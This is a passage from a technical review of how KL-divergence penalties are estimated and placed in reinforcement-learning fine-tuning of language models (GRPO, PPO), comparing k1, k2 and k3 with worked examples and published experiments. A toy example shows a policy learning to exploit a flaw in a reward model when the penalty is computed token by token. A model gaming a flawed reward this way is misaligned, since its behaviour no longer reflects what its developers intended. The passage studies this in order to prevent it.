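In the last column of the table, the penalty makes Policy 1 worse. It raises the probability of A, which is already too common, and lowers that of B, which has nearly disappeared. k1 is negative for an answer that the policy gives less often than the reference does, so subtracting k1 from the reward creates a bonus for that answer. k3 is never negative, so it can't create this bonus. When Policy 1 does give B, k3 is 293, and the program heavily penalises the policy for returning to what the reference would have done.

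k3 causes this trouble in the reward because it is never negative, the same property that made it attractive as a measurement. k2 in the reward has a milder form of the same fault, since ½(log r)² is also positive for B, at about 16.

The penalty now rewards the model for abandoning the reference's answers, so it does nothing to stop the process. On average, training minimises reverse KL minus forward KL, which is already −1.1 for Policy 1. The difference would be −3.2 if B's probability fell to one in a million, and it has no lower limit.

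Putting k3 in the reward also does almost nothing to resist small drifts. When one percentage point has moved from A to B, both directions of KL push B back by 0.010, but k3 in the reward pushes it back by only 0.0001, because the two KL gradients nearly cancel. It works tolerably for a newly common answer such as D, where its push is about three-quarters as strong as reverse KL's. That is not enough to make it safe, and Shah and colleagues saw training collapse when they used k3 in the reward.

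### Forward KL on average, but not in a typical batch

k3 in the loss is forward KL only as an average over very many samples. Its strong pull on B comes from a multiplier of −299 on an answer that 98% of 16-sample batches miss.

When B is missing from a batch, A has a multiplier of 0.33 and the other sampled answers have multipliers of zero. The table compares the average push in those batches with the average over all batches.

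| Answer in Policy 1 | k3 in the loss, all batches | k3 in the loss, batches without B | k1 in the reward, batches without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.299 | −0.030 | −0.037 |
| B | +0.299 | +0.0003 | +0.0004 |
| C | 0 | +0.030 | +0.036 |

In a typical batch, k3 in the loss behaves like a slightly weaker reverse-KL penalty. It lowers A, and C, which had not changed, gains most of what A loses. In the other 2% of batches, B usually appears once and its score gets a push of about 19, more than 60 times the average. The updates match forward KL only when averaged over both kinds of batch.

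Many training programs shrink any gradient that exceeds a set length, to prevent one bad batch from damaging the model. Zhang and colleagues use a limit of 1. Applied to the penalty in this example, that limit would reduce the average push on B from 0.299 to about 0.012, because the rare large steps restore B. Real training applies the limit to the combined gradient of reward and penalty over all the weights, so the exact reduction will differ, but the limit always shrinks the rare corrections first.

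The multiplier 1 − r has the same variance as r, the quantity that makes k3 noisy as a measurement. For Policy 1, its standard deviation is 9.5, against 0.23 for k1 in the reward. For Policy 2, the figures are 0.34 and 1.41, so k3 in the loss is steadier. This is partly because its multiplier cannot exceed 1, which also makes its push on D weak.

For developers who want to avoid extreme updates, Liu and colleagues suggest a bounded multiplier, such as the difference π(y) − π_ref(y), which they attribute to the MiniMax-01 model. It comes from minimising the squared difference between the two models' probabilities and always lies between −1 and 1. However, it is almost zero for behaviour that is rare under both models. An answer whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand gets a multiplier of 0.001, compared with 6.9 for k1 in the reward.

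### The restraint comes from the control variate

Tang and Munos have a neat argument that the restraining effect of k3 in the loss is an accident. It uses the general form of the estimate, which adds any multiple λ of the control variate r − 1 to k1:

k_λ = −log r + λ(r − 1)

Differentiating k_λ gives a multiplier of 1 − λr. The 1 has no effect on average, so the expected gradient in the loss is

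E_π[∇k_λ] = λ · ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

With λ = 0 the estimate is k1, which does not restrain the policy. With λ = 1 it is k3, which does, and λ = 2 doubles the restraint. Setting λ = −1 would drive the policy away from the reference. The λ term produces the whole regularising effect, though a programmer could reasonably regard it as optional because all of these estimates have the correct average value.

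In the running example, the estimate is most precise when λ is about 0.02 for Policy 1 and about 4 for Policy 2. Fitting λ to samples, as Amini and colleagues did, is sensible when the estimate is only a measurement. But when the estimate is part of a loss, the same adjustment would cut the penalty to a fiftieth of its strength for Policy 1, where a common answer has disappeared, and quadruple it for Policy 2.

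### Bug or design option?

All sides in this debate accept the algebra, but they disagree about whether a forward-KL gradient is a mistake in code described as penalising reverse KL.

Tang and Munos call it "a bug rather than a design". They found losses of this kind in the pseudocode for GRPO and in open-source projects such as TRL and Open Instruct. The λ argument is their best evidence, since a penalty whose strength depends on a noise-reduction setting is unlikely to be intentional. The history also supports them. According to Liu and colleagues, GRPO's developers justified k3 by citing Schulman's result that it estimates KL without bias, but that result applies to the estimator's value, not its gradient.

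Zhang and colleagues treat the direction of KL as one of several settings in a general framework. A developer can choose forward or reverse KL, and a loss that the program differentiates throughout or one that holds the multiplier fixed. The framework also includes "unnormalised" KL, which adds a correction for distributions that do not sum to one:

unnormalised KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + Σ (π_ref(y) − π(y))

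Zhang and colleagues show that the average of k3 is the unnormalised KL. This gives k3 a sound derivation, but it does not justify using k3 in the loss. For ordinary probability distributions, the correction term is zero, so the full gradient of unnormalised KL is the same as that of reverse KL. Accordingly, their formula for the reverse case uses a log-ratio as the multiplier, not 1 − r.

They do not defend GRPO's version either. Their complaint is that it omits an importance weight, the ratio of the current policy's probability for a sample to that of the policy that produced it. Programs need this weight when their samples come from an older policy, but it has an effect even when the two policies are the same. The weight then equals 1, yet its derivative is ∇log π(y), so differentiating weight × k3 brings back the missing sampling part:

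(r − 1 − log r) + (1 − r) = −log r

The left-hand terms are the multipliers for k3 in the reward and k3 in the loss. Their sum equals the multiplier for k1 in the reward for every answer, not just on average. A program that uses k3 correctly, with both terms, therefore has the same gradient as one that uses k1 in the reward. k3's lower variance helps when measuring the divergence but gives no benefit in training. A better way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline. Tang and Munos use the average log-ratio of the other answers in the batch, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged because a constant multiplier contributes nothing on average.

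Liu and colleagues take a position between the two. They describe 1 − r as a first-order approximation to −log r, accurate when r is close to 1. This is compatible with calling 1 − r the exact gradient of forward KL, since the two directions of KL agree for small changes. Liu and colleagues prefer k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss, but acknowledge that a weaker restraint on answers whose probability the policy has raised might sometimes be useful.

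Benchmark results have not settled whether forward or reverse KL performs better. Zhang and colleagues compared properly weighted versions of both penalties on two sets of 30 competition maths problems. With the multiplier held fixed, forward KL scored higher on the 2024 set (59.1% to 57.1%) and reverse KL on the 2025 set (50.7% to 48.3%), but each gap is smaller than one problem. The experiments also regularly updated the reference to a recent copy of the policy, so they are weak evidence about a penalty meant to hold a model near a fixed starting point.

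For a developer who wants reverse KL, using k3 in the loss is a bug that takes one line of code to fix. A developer might still deliberately choose forward KL, for instance to keep common answers from disappearing. They should then set β for forward KL, track forward KL during training, and accept that it only weakly discourages answers the reference model almost never gave.

All these equivalences also require samples from the current policy. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) compares the gradient of a loss based on squared log-ratios with Zhang and colleagues' reverse-KL gradient when the samples come from an older policy. For each answer, the two gradients differ by a factor of the importance weight. An answer that has become ten times more likely since it was sampled counts ten times as much in one gradient as in the other.

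## What happens in training when the estimator changes?

Changing the KL estimator, or moving it between the reward and the loss, has made almost no difference in some training runs and ruined the model in others. In the broadest comparison, Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition maths questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. For each problem, the model wrote five answers of up to 1,024 tokens, and the algorithm compared each answer's reward with the average reward of the other four. All samples came from the current policy, so the gradients derived in the previous section apply directly.

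### Two placements that failed

Shah and colleagues tried k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

| Placement | Average gradient | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Stable at 0.05, unstable at 1 | Unstable except at 0.1 |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
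| k3 in the loss | Forward KL | Stable | Stable |

(For Qwen with k1 in the loss, the paper's text and a figure caption disagree about 0.1 and 0.3.)

The collapse with k3 in the reward fits the theory, because this placement penalises the policy for returning to answers it has nearly dropped. The instability with k1 in the loss is harder to explain. Its gradient averages to zero, so these runs should have matched runs without a penalty, and the stable ones did. Shah and colleagues suggest that noise destabilised the others. In each update, k1 in the loss pushes down the probability of every sampled answer with a multiplier of β, while the multiplier from the reward is never larger than 1. At β = 1, the noise can outweigh the reward. The noise is far smaller at β = 0.05, yet Llama was unstable there and stable at 0.1. Chance differences between runs may explain part of that pattern, but only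 repeated runs at each β could show how much.

Gradient bias did not predict which runs would fail. In the binary-sequence model, where the true gradient is known, only k1 in the reward had little bias. But k3 in the loss trained both language models without trouble. Its average gradient is biased but still pulls the policy towards the reference.

### k1 in the reward against k3 in the loss

Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable placements on two maths tests and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions from the MMLU exam. They averaged accuracy over 32 answers per question and three seeds. Putting k1 in the reward gave higher accuracy on every test with both models. The average relative gain was 6.21% on maths and 19.06% on science for Qwen at β = 0.05, and 15.94% on maths and 3.65% on science for Llama. A relative gain of 19% would raise a score of 40% to about 48%.

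A further test with Qwen suggests that k3 itself is not the problem. Shah and colleagues put each estimator in both the reward and the loss, which gives the correct gradient with either estimator. After 150 steps at β = 0.1, k1 in both places, k3 in both places and k1 in the reward alone all beat k3 in the loss alone. k1 in the reward alone was best on maths, and k3 in both places was best on science.

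However, any penalty may have hurt performance in these tasks. Accuracy fell as β rose under both stable placements. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to predict the inputs or outputs of short pieces of code, the run without a penalty did best. A placement could therefore score higher simply because it restrains the model less. Comparing placements at equal β does not rule this out, because the same β can restrain the model by different amounts under different divergences.

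Shah and colleagues' measurements of the Qwen runs are compatible with this explanation. Forward KL stayed lower with k3 in the loss, as k3's gradient would suggest. Entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities are, stayed lower with k1 in the reward. They write that neither observation directly explains the gap in accuracy. A plot of accuracy against reverse KL would have been more informative.

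The comparison also changes both the gradient at each token and whether a token is penalised for later drift. k1 in the reward penalises each token for drift later in the answer, while k3 in the loss penalises only the drift at that token. Either difference could explain the advantage of k1 in the reward. Testing k2 in the loss would separate them, because it has the reverse-KL gradient at each token but ignores later ones. Shah and colleagues left k2 out of their study. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes k3+, an option in the training library verl that would make the test easy. It reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2, so a developer could change only the gradient.

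Accuracy is also a poor measure of which behaviours changed. The two gradients differ most for answers that training has made much rarer or much more common, and the study tests neither. Its reward comes from a checker that is hard to exploit, so the results do not show which placement would better protect a model from a flawed reward model.

### When the policy stays close to the reference

Tang and Munos trained the same Llama model on the same problems and plotted training reward against reverse KL, so that a looser penalty would not look better just because it was looser. With a β of 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient produced nearly the same curve. k1 in the loss needed more KL to reach the same reward, whatever the value of β.

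If the two methods also share a curve at higher β, Shah and colleagues may have found a gap because their k3 runs stopped at an earlier point on that curve. The experiments also differ in that Tang and Munos measured reward during training, while Shah and colleagues measured accuracy on separate tests.

Tang and Munos suspect that the curves agree because the policy stayed close to the reference, where forward and reverse KL are nearly equal. The multipliers show how close is close enough. Let s be log(π/π_ref) for a sampled token. The multiplier is s for reverse KL, and for k3 in the loss it is

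1 − e^(−s) = s − s²/2 + …

so the relative gap between them is about s/2 when s is small.

| Change in a token's probability | Reverse-KL multiplier | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by 1% | 0.0100 | 0.0099 |
| Raised by 10% | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| Doubled | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Halved | −0.69 | −1.00 |
| Cut to a tenth | −2.3 | −9.0 |

The gap between the two multipliers depends on the change at each token, which can't be determined from the total KL. Suppose a 500-token answer has a KL of 1 nat. If the drift is spread evenly, a typical log-ratio is about 0.06, and the multipliers differ by about 3%. If the drift is all on five tokens, a typical log-ratio there is about 0.63. With k3 in the loss, the push is then about a quarter weaker than with the other multiplier on tokens that have become more likely, and about 40% stronger on tokens that have become less likely.

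The curves may also agree because the penalty was weak. At β = 0.001, the penalty for a drift of 10 nats is 0.01, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. A β this small would allow a very large drift at the optimum, so the policy probably stayed close because training was short. Tang and Munos expect that the choice of divergence might matter in long runs, which they did not test.

Tang and Munos used a bandit problem small enough to train to convergence. With k3 in the loss, the policy ended near the forward-KL optimum. When they raised the number of samples per update from 4 to 16 and then 64, the correct gradient brought the policy closer to the intended optimum, but the error with k3 levelled off.

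### Estimates for whole answers

The choice of estimator matters much more when training applies the estimator to a whole answer at once. This approach suits diffusion language models, which start from masked tokens and fill them in over many steps, in no fixed order, so they have no readily available probability for each token given the ones before it. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, therefore treat the answer as a single choice and replace its log-probability with a lower bound, which they estimate by masking tokens at random. They trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles with each of the three estimators in the loss.

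k2 trained smoothly and reached the highest reward. With k3, the reward stayed low, and both the KL estimate and the gradient had rare but extreme spikes. With k1, the reward rose at first and then fell to zero.

The spikes come from the exponential in k3. If each token in a 256-token answer has become 5% less likely, the multiplier for the whole answer is about −500,000 with k3 but only −13 with k2. Ou and colleagues capped the gradient's length at 0.2, so a spike could not cause a huge step. But it could still make up almost the entire step, leaving the reward with little influence, which may be why the model failed to learn.

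Training with k1 probably failed for a different reason. Ou and colleagues used each batch of answers for several updates, eight in their standard setting. After the first update, the answers no longer come from the current policy, and the gradient of k1 stops averaging to zero. Each further update then lowers the probability of the same answers. This would explain why the k1 estimate fell far below zero before the collapse, even though a true KL divergence is never negative.

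Ou and colleagues also replaced k3 with k2 in diffu-GRPO, an earlier method for diffusion models that works token by token. Shah and colleagues did not make this swap in their study. The table shows diffu-GRPO's accuracy on Sudoku at three answer lengths.

| Method | 128 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token by token, k3 | 26.7% | 24.1% | 15.9% |
| Token by token, k2 | 26.3% | 23.1% | 18.8% |
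| Whole answer, k2 | 92.7% | 84.7% | 80.5% |

Changing only the gradient had little effect here, as in the 8-billion-parameter runs by Tang and Munos. This makes it more plausible that k1 in the reward performed better in the other study for a reason other than the direction of KL. The evidence is limited because both token-by-token versions learned so little that a better penalty may not have been able to help. The test also covers only one model and one puzzle.

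### When the algorithm rescales rewards

k1 in the reward was the best single placement for Shah and colleagues, but Yao and colleagues saw training collapse when they put the penalty in the reward. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters on about 12,000 maths problems, and the collapse happened at all three sizes.

One important difference is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, while the algorithm in the other study does not. Yao and colleagues show that this division distorts a penalty inside the reward, most of all when every answer in a group is correct. Suppose five correct answers have log-ratios of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 nats, and β is 0.01. Without a penalty, the rewards are equal and the group causes no update. With the penalty in the reward, they range from 0.99 to 0.95, and GRPO turns them into multipliers from +1.41 to −1.41.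 For comparison, in a group with two correct answers and three wrong ones, the reward alone gives multipliers of +1.22 for the correct answers and −0.82 for the wrong ones. The penalty is therefore as strong as a difference in correctness, and lowering β would not weaken it here, because β cancels in the division.

As a model improves, more of its groups contain only correct answers, so this problem should grow during training. It may not fully explain the collapse. The answers in these runs could be up to 8,192 tokens long, eight times the limit in the study by Shah and colleagues, so the summed log-ratios could also be much larger.

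Yao and colleagues avoid the distortion by subtracting the penalty after normalising the rewards. They enter the penalty as a fixed number for each token, so they can use either k1 or k3 in the same position. They chose k1 because it can be positive or negative, so it can favour some tokens and penalise others, while k3 can only penalise. They report that the two estimators differ most clearly when the penalty is forward KL. With reverse KL, the final scores of the 1.7-billion-parameter model are mixed. The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of 16 answers was correct.

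| Test | k1 | k3 | k3 minus its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 85.3 | 84.8 | 68.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 27.0 | 32.2 | 20.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.3 | 11.8 | 19.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 74.5 | 79.2 | 76.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 59.1 | 58.6 | 54.1 |
| MinervaMath | 47.2 | 48.0 | 47.8 |

Each estimator leads on three tests. The largest gaps are on the two AIME sets, which have only 30 problems each, so the 8.5-point difference on AIME 2025 amounts to fewer than three problems. The published margins of error reflect variation between sampled answers, not between training runs.

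The last column shows what happened when Yao and colleagues tested whether k3 does worse because it is never negative. They subtracted an average KL for the remaining tokens so that the penalty could take either sign. Scores fell on five of the six tests, and the researchers suggest that their average was too crude. Another reason, based on the theory, is that subtracting an average does not change which tokens k3 penalises most, and k3 still penalises tokens that have become much rarer as well as those that have become much more common.

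These k3 runs are also evidence that k3 doesn't always fail when it enters as a fixed number. Shah and colleagues saw that setup collapse at every β they tried, but their lowest was 0.05, five times the 0.01 that Yao and colleagues used. A small enough β may make the faulty push too weak to do visible damage.

k3 can also be useful where a program needs the size of a change and not a direction for the penalty. In *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026), the estimators help decide which updates the program should clip, and k3 gave the best results on Qwen3-1.7B.

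Practical advice has so far mostly followed Shah and colleagues. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends that GRPO users move the KL term from the loss to the reward. It relies on earlier studies instead of new runs and describes k3 in the loss as a penalty that "barely regularizes despite a reasonable β". The experiments do not support that description. Using k3 in the loss kept forward KL lower than using k1 in the reward, and in the runs by Tang and Munos it limited drift about as efficiently as the correct gradient. Moving the penalty into the reward is also risky if GRPO still divides by the standard deviation. A developer who wants a reverse-KL gradient can avoid that division by subtracting k1 after normalisation or by using k2 in the loss.

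## What goes uncharged when the penalty is computed per token, clipped or on old samples?

The gradients derived so far assume that each answer is a single choice sampled from the current policy. Training programs usually compute the penalty token by token. Some cap extreme values, and many reuse answers from an older policy or replace the reference model partway through. Each of these shortcuts reduces or removes the penalty on some kind of drift.

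### Early tokens that lead to later drift

Because the reverse KL of a whole answer is a sum of per-token KLs, averaged over the openings that the policy generates, training can change it in two ways: by changing the next-token distribution after a given opening, or by changing how often the policy reaches that opening. Let s_t be log(π/π_ref) for the token at position t, and let g_t be the gradient of its log-probability. Tang and Munos split the gradient accordingly:

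∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[Σ_t g_t · s_t] + E_π[Σ_t g_t · (s_{t+1} + … + s_T)]

The first average covers each token's own divergence, and the second covers the divergence of the tokens after it. A program that adds a separate penalty for each token to the loss computes only the first average, even with k2 and fresh samples.

Suppose every answer has two tokens, and the reference model starts with "a" or "b" equally often. Only one token can follow "a", and that answer gets a reward of 0.8. After "b", the reference model generates "x" 1% of the time and "z" otherwise. "bx" gets a reward of 1 because it exploits a flaw in the reward model, while "bz" gets 0. With β at 0.1, the table compares the best policy under the whole-answer penalty with the policy that training would converge to if the penalty counted only each token's own divergence.

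| | Whole-answer penalty | Token-by-token penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with "b" | 7% | 88% |
| Writes "x" after "b" | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Average reward | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0.76 | 4.3 |
| Objective J | 0.74 | 0.54 |

Both policies almost always write "x" after "b", because the extra reward outweighs the penalty of 0.46. The whole-answer penalty also applies that 0.46 to the choice of "b", which makes "b" a worse opening than "a". The token-by-token penalty doesn't, so the policy trained with it opens with "b" and reaches the exploit in most of its answers. The divergence that follows "b" is 4.56 nats, so the odds of "b" are too high by a factor of e^4.56, or 95.

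A program can restore the missing term by multiplying each token's gradient by the sum s_t + … + s_T instead of s_t alone. The sum can leave out the log-ratios of earlier tokens because a token cannot affect what came before it, so those terms average to zero. Yao and colleagues prove that a token-by-token loss omits the same kind of term for other f-divergences. Their remedy for reverse KL needs only a running sum of log-ratios the program has already computed.

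k3 in the loss has a further gap. At each token its average gradient is that of forward KL, but the openings come from the policy, whereas whole-answer forward KL would draw them from the reference. Tang and Munos conclude that the result is not the gradient of either whole-answer KL. If the policy now opens with "a" once in a thousand answers, whole-answer forward KL would still give what happens after "a" a weight of 0.5. Token-by-token k3 gives it a weight of 0.001. Once the policy has abandoned an opening, changes to what it would write next cost almost nothing.

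Restoring the term helped in an experiment with a large initial divergence. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, with no other reward. The whole-answer gradient reduced the KL faster than the best token-by-token version, and the cumulative sum reduced it faster still.

The results for reward training are mixed. The table averages the pass@16 scores that Yao and colleagues report for six maths tests. They apply their cumulative penalty after GRPO has normalised the rewards.

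| Qwen3 base model | No penalty | Token-by-token penalty in the loss | Cumulative penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| 4 billion | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| 30 billion | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

The cumulative penalty performed much better than the token-by-token one on the largest model but slightly worse on the middle model. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the missing term, because the cumulative penalty gets a correction for old samples that the token-by-token loss term lacks, and summing makes it stronger at the same β.

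### Averaging over the length of an answer

GRPO divides the loss for each answer by the answer's length. This shrinks the gradients from the reward and the penalty by the same factor, so the balance between them within a single answer does not change. In the formula, only the penalty seems to shrink, because five nats of drift average 0.05 per token over 100 tokens and 0.005 over 1,000, while the reward term is the same for every token and so has the same average at any length.

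Dividing each answer's loss by its length changes the balance between answers. The reward and the penalty each have a tenth as much effect per token in a 1,000-token answer as in a 100-token answer. Because all answers share the same model parameters, rewards earned by short answers can outweigh the penalty on drift in long ones. Shah and colleagues instead divided by the number of tokens in the whole batch, which gives every token equal weight.

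Averaging matters more if a program subtracts the mean log-ratio from the reward instead of the sum. The penalty for five nats of drift is then 0.05β in a 100-token answer and 0.005β in a 1,000-token one, so the policy can reduce the penalty for a short burst of drift by surrounding it with ordinary text.

### Clipping the log-ratio

A few answers with extreme log-ratios can dominate a batch, so some programs clip the log-ratio to a range from −τ to τ. When the clipped value is part of the reward, an answer's penalty stops growing at βτ, however much further the answer drifts. If the program instead differentiates a clipped k2 in the loss, the derivative beyond τ is zero, so the penalty stops acting on the answers that have drifted furthest.

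Clipping reduces the penalty for new behaviour much more than the penalty for lost behaviour. In the four-answer example with τ = 2, the clipped log-ratio still averages 0.36 for Policy 1, which dropped B, because most of that average comes from A, whose log-ratio is only 0.4. For Policy 2, which raised D, the average falls from 0.37 to 0.11 because D's log-ratio of 4.6 is clipped to 2.

The clipped penalty also no longer depends on how rare an answer was under the reference. When the reference gives D once in a billion tries, only D earns a reward of 1, and β is 0.1, full reverse KL limits D to about 0.002% of answers, as calculated earlier. With clipping at τ = 2, the penalty for always giving D is 0.2, well below the reward of 1, so the best policy always gives D.

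Kenton Tang and colleagues show why more data does not fix this. They compare the objective that a program measures, with a learned reward and a clipped penalty, with the true objective. The difference is at most the sum of three errors: one from sampling, one from the reward model, and one from clipping. For rewards between 0 and 1, with n prompts and K answers to each, the sampling error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

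(1 + 2βτ) · (√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK)))

This limit shrinks as n grows. Raising K alone does not remove it, because the first square root depends only on the number of prompts. The clipping error is β times the average amount that clipping removes from the log-ratio, so it does not depend on n or K. The table gives the limit and the clipping error for Policy 2, with β = 0.1, eight answers per prompt and 95% confidence.

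| | Sampling error, at most | Clipping error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, τ = 2 | 0.089 | 0.026 |
| 1,000 prompts, τ = 5 | 0.127 | 0 |
| 100,000 prompts, τ = 2 | 0.009 | 0.026 |
| 100,000 prompts, τ = 5 | 0.013 | 0 |

The lower threshold gives a smaller total error with 1,000 prompts, but the higher one does with 100,000. A developer who collects more data should therefore raise τ, or clipping will become the main source of error.

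### Answers from an older policy

Many systems train on answers from an older copy of the policy. In asynchronous training, some machines keep generating answers while others update the weights, so every answer is some steps out of date. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* adds that the generating and training copies can differ even with no delay, because the generation software may use different numerical precision or sampling settings from the training software.

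If the answers come from an older policy μ, the average of k1 is

E_μ[log(π/π_ref)] = KL(μ‖π_ref) − KL(μ‖π)

This quantity falls as the policy moves away from its old answers, and it is neither direction of KL between the policy and the reference. The next table shows an extreme case, in which the answers were sampled at the start of training, when the policy was identical to the reference.

| | True reverse KL | k1 on old answers | k3 on old answers |
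|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 (B dropped) | 0.36 | −1.47 | 88 |
| Policy 2 (D raised) | 0.37 | −0.10 | 0.014 |

k3 hugely exaggerates the loss of B, which is still common in the old answers, and almost misses the rise of D, which is still rare in them.

The standard correction is to multiply each answer's contribution by its importance weight, w = π(y)/μ(y). Averages over old answers then equal averages over current ones. But weighting can't make up for answers missing from the batch, as those the older policy rarely gave often are. Answer D has a weight of 100 and appears once in a thousand samples. About 98% of batches of 16 don't include it, and in those batches the weighted k1 is about −0.09.

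The weight w of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' weights, and its variance grows exponentially with length. Suppose the logarithm of each token's weight is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, independently of the other tokens. The variance of the weight is then about 0.0025 for one token and about 11 for a 1,000-token answer, so 1,000 old answers of that length carry about as much information as 82 fresh ones. If the answers are 4,000 tokens long, 1,000 old ones carry less information than a single fresh one.

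Most programs therefore weight each token separately. This corrects for how often the policy picks a token after a given opening, but not for how often it reaches that opening. If the older policy opened with "b" 7% of the time and the current one does so 88% of the time, token-level weights still count the drift after "b" as if the policy opened with "b" 7% of the time. According to Shah and colleagues, common implementations use token-level weights when KL is in the reward and no weights when it is in the loss, as in GRPO.

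The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) introduced a correction that multiplies k3 in the loss by the token-level weight. *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a commentary on the report, explains that the correction is needed because plain k3 can produce unbounded gradients when the policy gives a token a much lower probability than the reference does. If the program differentiates both the weight and k3, the result is the reverse-KL multiplier shown earlier, scaled by the weight to −w · log r.

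Suppose the reference and the older policy both gave a token a probability of 30%, and the current policy gives it 0.1%. Plain k3 then has a multiplier of −299, while the corrected version has −0.019. The correction stops such tokens from dominating an update, but it also removes nearly all of the gradient that would have raised the token's probability again. It also doesn't restore the missing term for later tokens because, as Yao and colleagues note, reweighting samples and counting later drift solve separate problems.

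*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* avoids importance weights by using an equation that holds at the best policy π. For every answer to a prompt, β · log(π/μ) equals the reward minus a constant shared by all answers to that prompt, where μ is the reference policy. Training can fit this equation to old answers by least squares. If those answers cover all the possibilities and the model can satisfy the equation exactly, how often each answer appears doesn't affect the solution. Otherwise, the solution depends on which answers the older policy gave most often.

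### Training with a delay

Shah and colleagues tested four placements of the penalty in asynchronous training, where none of them gives the correct whole-answer gradient. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for up to 350 steps on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, with delays of 5, 10 and 20 steps. Answers could be up to 4,096 tokens long, and β was 0.005. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH with a delay of 10 steps.

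| Penalty | Countdown, delays of 5, 10 and 20 | MATH, delay of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unstable | Unstable |
| k1 in the reward | Stable | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Unstable | Unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Unstable | Unstable |
| k3 in the loss | Stable | Stable |

The two placements that were stable on fresh samples were also stable here. When Shah and colleagues evaluated the final MATH models, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss on every test.

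In the code-prediction task, the run without a penalty did best when samples were fresh, but with delayed samples, training was stable with even a very weak penalty and unstable without one. At β = 0.005, a drift of 10 nats adds a penalty of only 0.05, so the penalty probably did not work by outweighing the reward for good but unusual answers. It may have helped by damping the errors that build up when a model keeps updating on old samples, though the experiments do not test this.

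### Moving the reference

Some training methods replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy. KL from the reference then drops to zero, and all the drift up to that point becomes free. If training reaches the best policy before each reset, the exponential factors multiply, and after n stages the policy is

π_n(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(n · R(y)/β)

This is the best policy for a fixed reference with a penalty weight of β/n. With β again at 0.1, the first stage raises the probability of the same one-in-a-billion answer to 0.002%, the second to 33% and the third to 99.99%. A developer who looked only at KL from the latest reference would not see how far the model had moved in total.

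Shah and colleagues cite earlier work in which regularly resetting the reference closed the performance gap between training with and without a penalty. That fits the formula, since each reset weakens the penalty on total drift. Zhang and Ba use an exponential moving average of the policy as the reference, so the penalty on past drift fades gradually. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* uses whichever policy generated the answers as the reference, with no separate reference model.

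A penalty can also use both the original model and a recent one. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, give the starting model π_0 a share α of the penalty and the current policy π_t the remaining 1 − α. Adding the log-ratios shows that this equals a single reverse-KL penalty against a blend of the two:

π_blend(y) ∝ π_0(y)^α · π_t(y)^(1−α)

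The blend moves with the policy but always includes the starting model, so total drift is still penalized. If each round reached its best policy, the process would settle on the same policy as training with a fixed penalty against π_0 of weight αβ. With α at 0.5, for example, the effective weight on total drift is half of β.

He and colleagues compared the two-part penalty with ordinary PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on a helpfulness task. A language-model judge preferred the PPO model to the starting model 81% of the time. With the two-part penalty, the figure was 88%, or 90% if they also kept PPO's usual limit on each update. A weaker penalty on total drift could by itself explain a higher reward, but the new versions also had higher reward at the same KL.

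### Dropping the penalty

Without a penalty, the main remaining restraint in many systems is PPO's limit on each update, which GRPO also uses. For each token, the program computes ρ, the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the answer was sampled, and maximises

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

The advantage, A, is positive for an answer that scored better than expected. If A is positive and ε is 0.2, that answer stops pushing up the token's probability once the token has become 20% more likely.

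This limit compares the policy with a recent copy of itself, not with the original reference, so it controls how quickly behaviour changes without penalising the total change. Increases of 20% compound, and about 63 of them raise a token's probability from one in a million to one in ten.

Shah and colleagues cite DAPO, an open training system from 2025, as an example of work that argues for removing the penalty because doing so lets the model explore further and reduces the memory needed for training. They also note that Prime-RL, the library they used for their asynchronous runs, seems to have removed its KL loss. *DeepSeek-V3.2* allows the penalty to be weaker, or absent, in some domains.

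In the maths results from Yao and colleagues, removing the token-by-token penalty raised the 30-billion-parameter model's average score by 2.7 points but lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's by 9.2, so the results don't support a general rule about whether that penalty helps. At all three model sizes, the cumulative penalty scored higher than no penalty. The largest model's poor result with the token-by-token penalty may therefore come from how the program applied the penalty rather than from having one.

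## Does the direction of KL decide whether variety and old skills survive?

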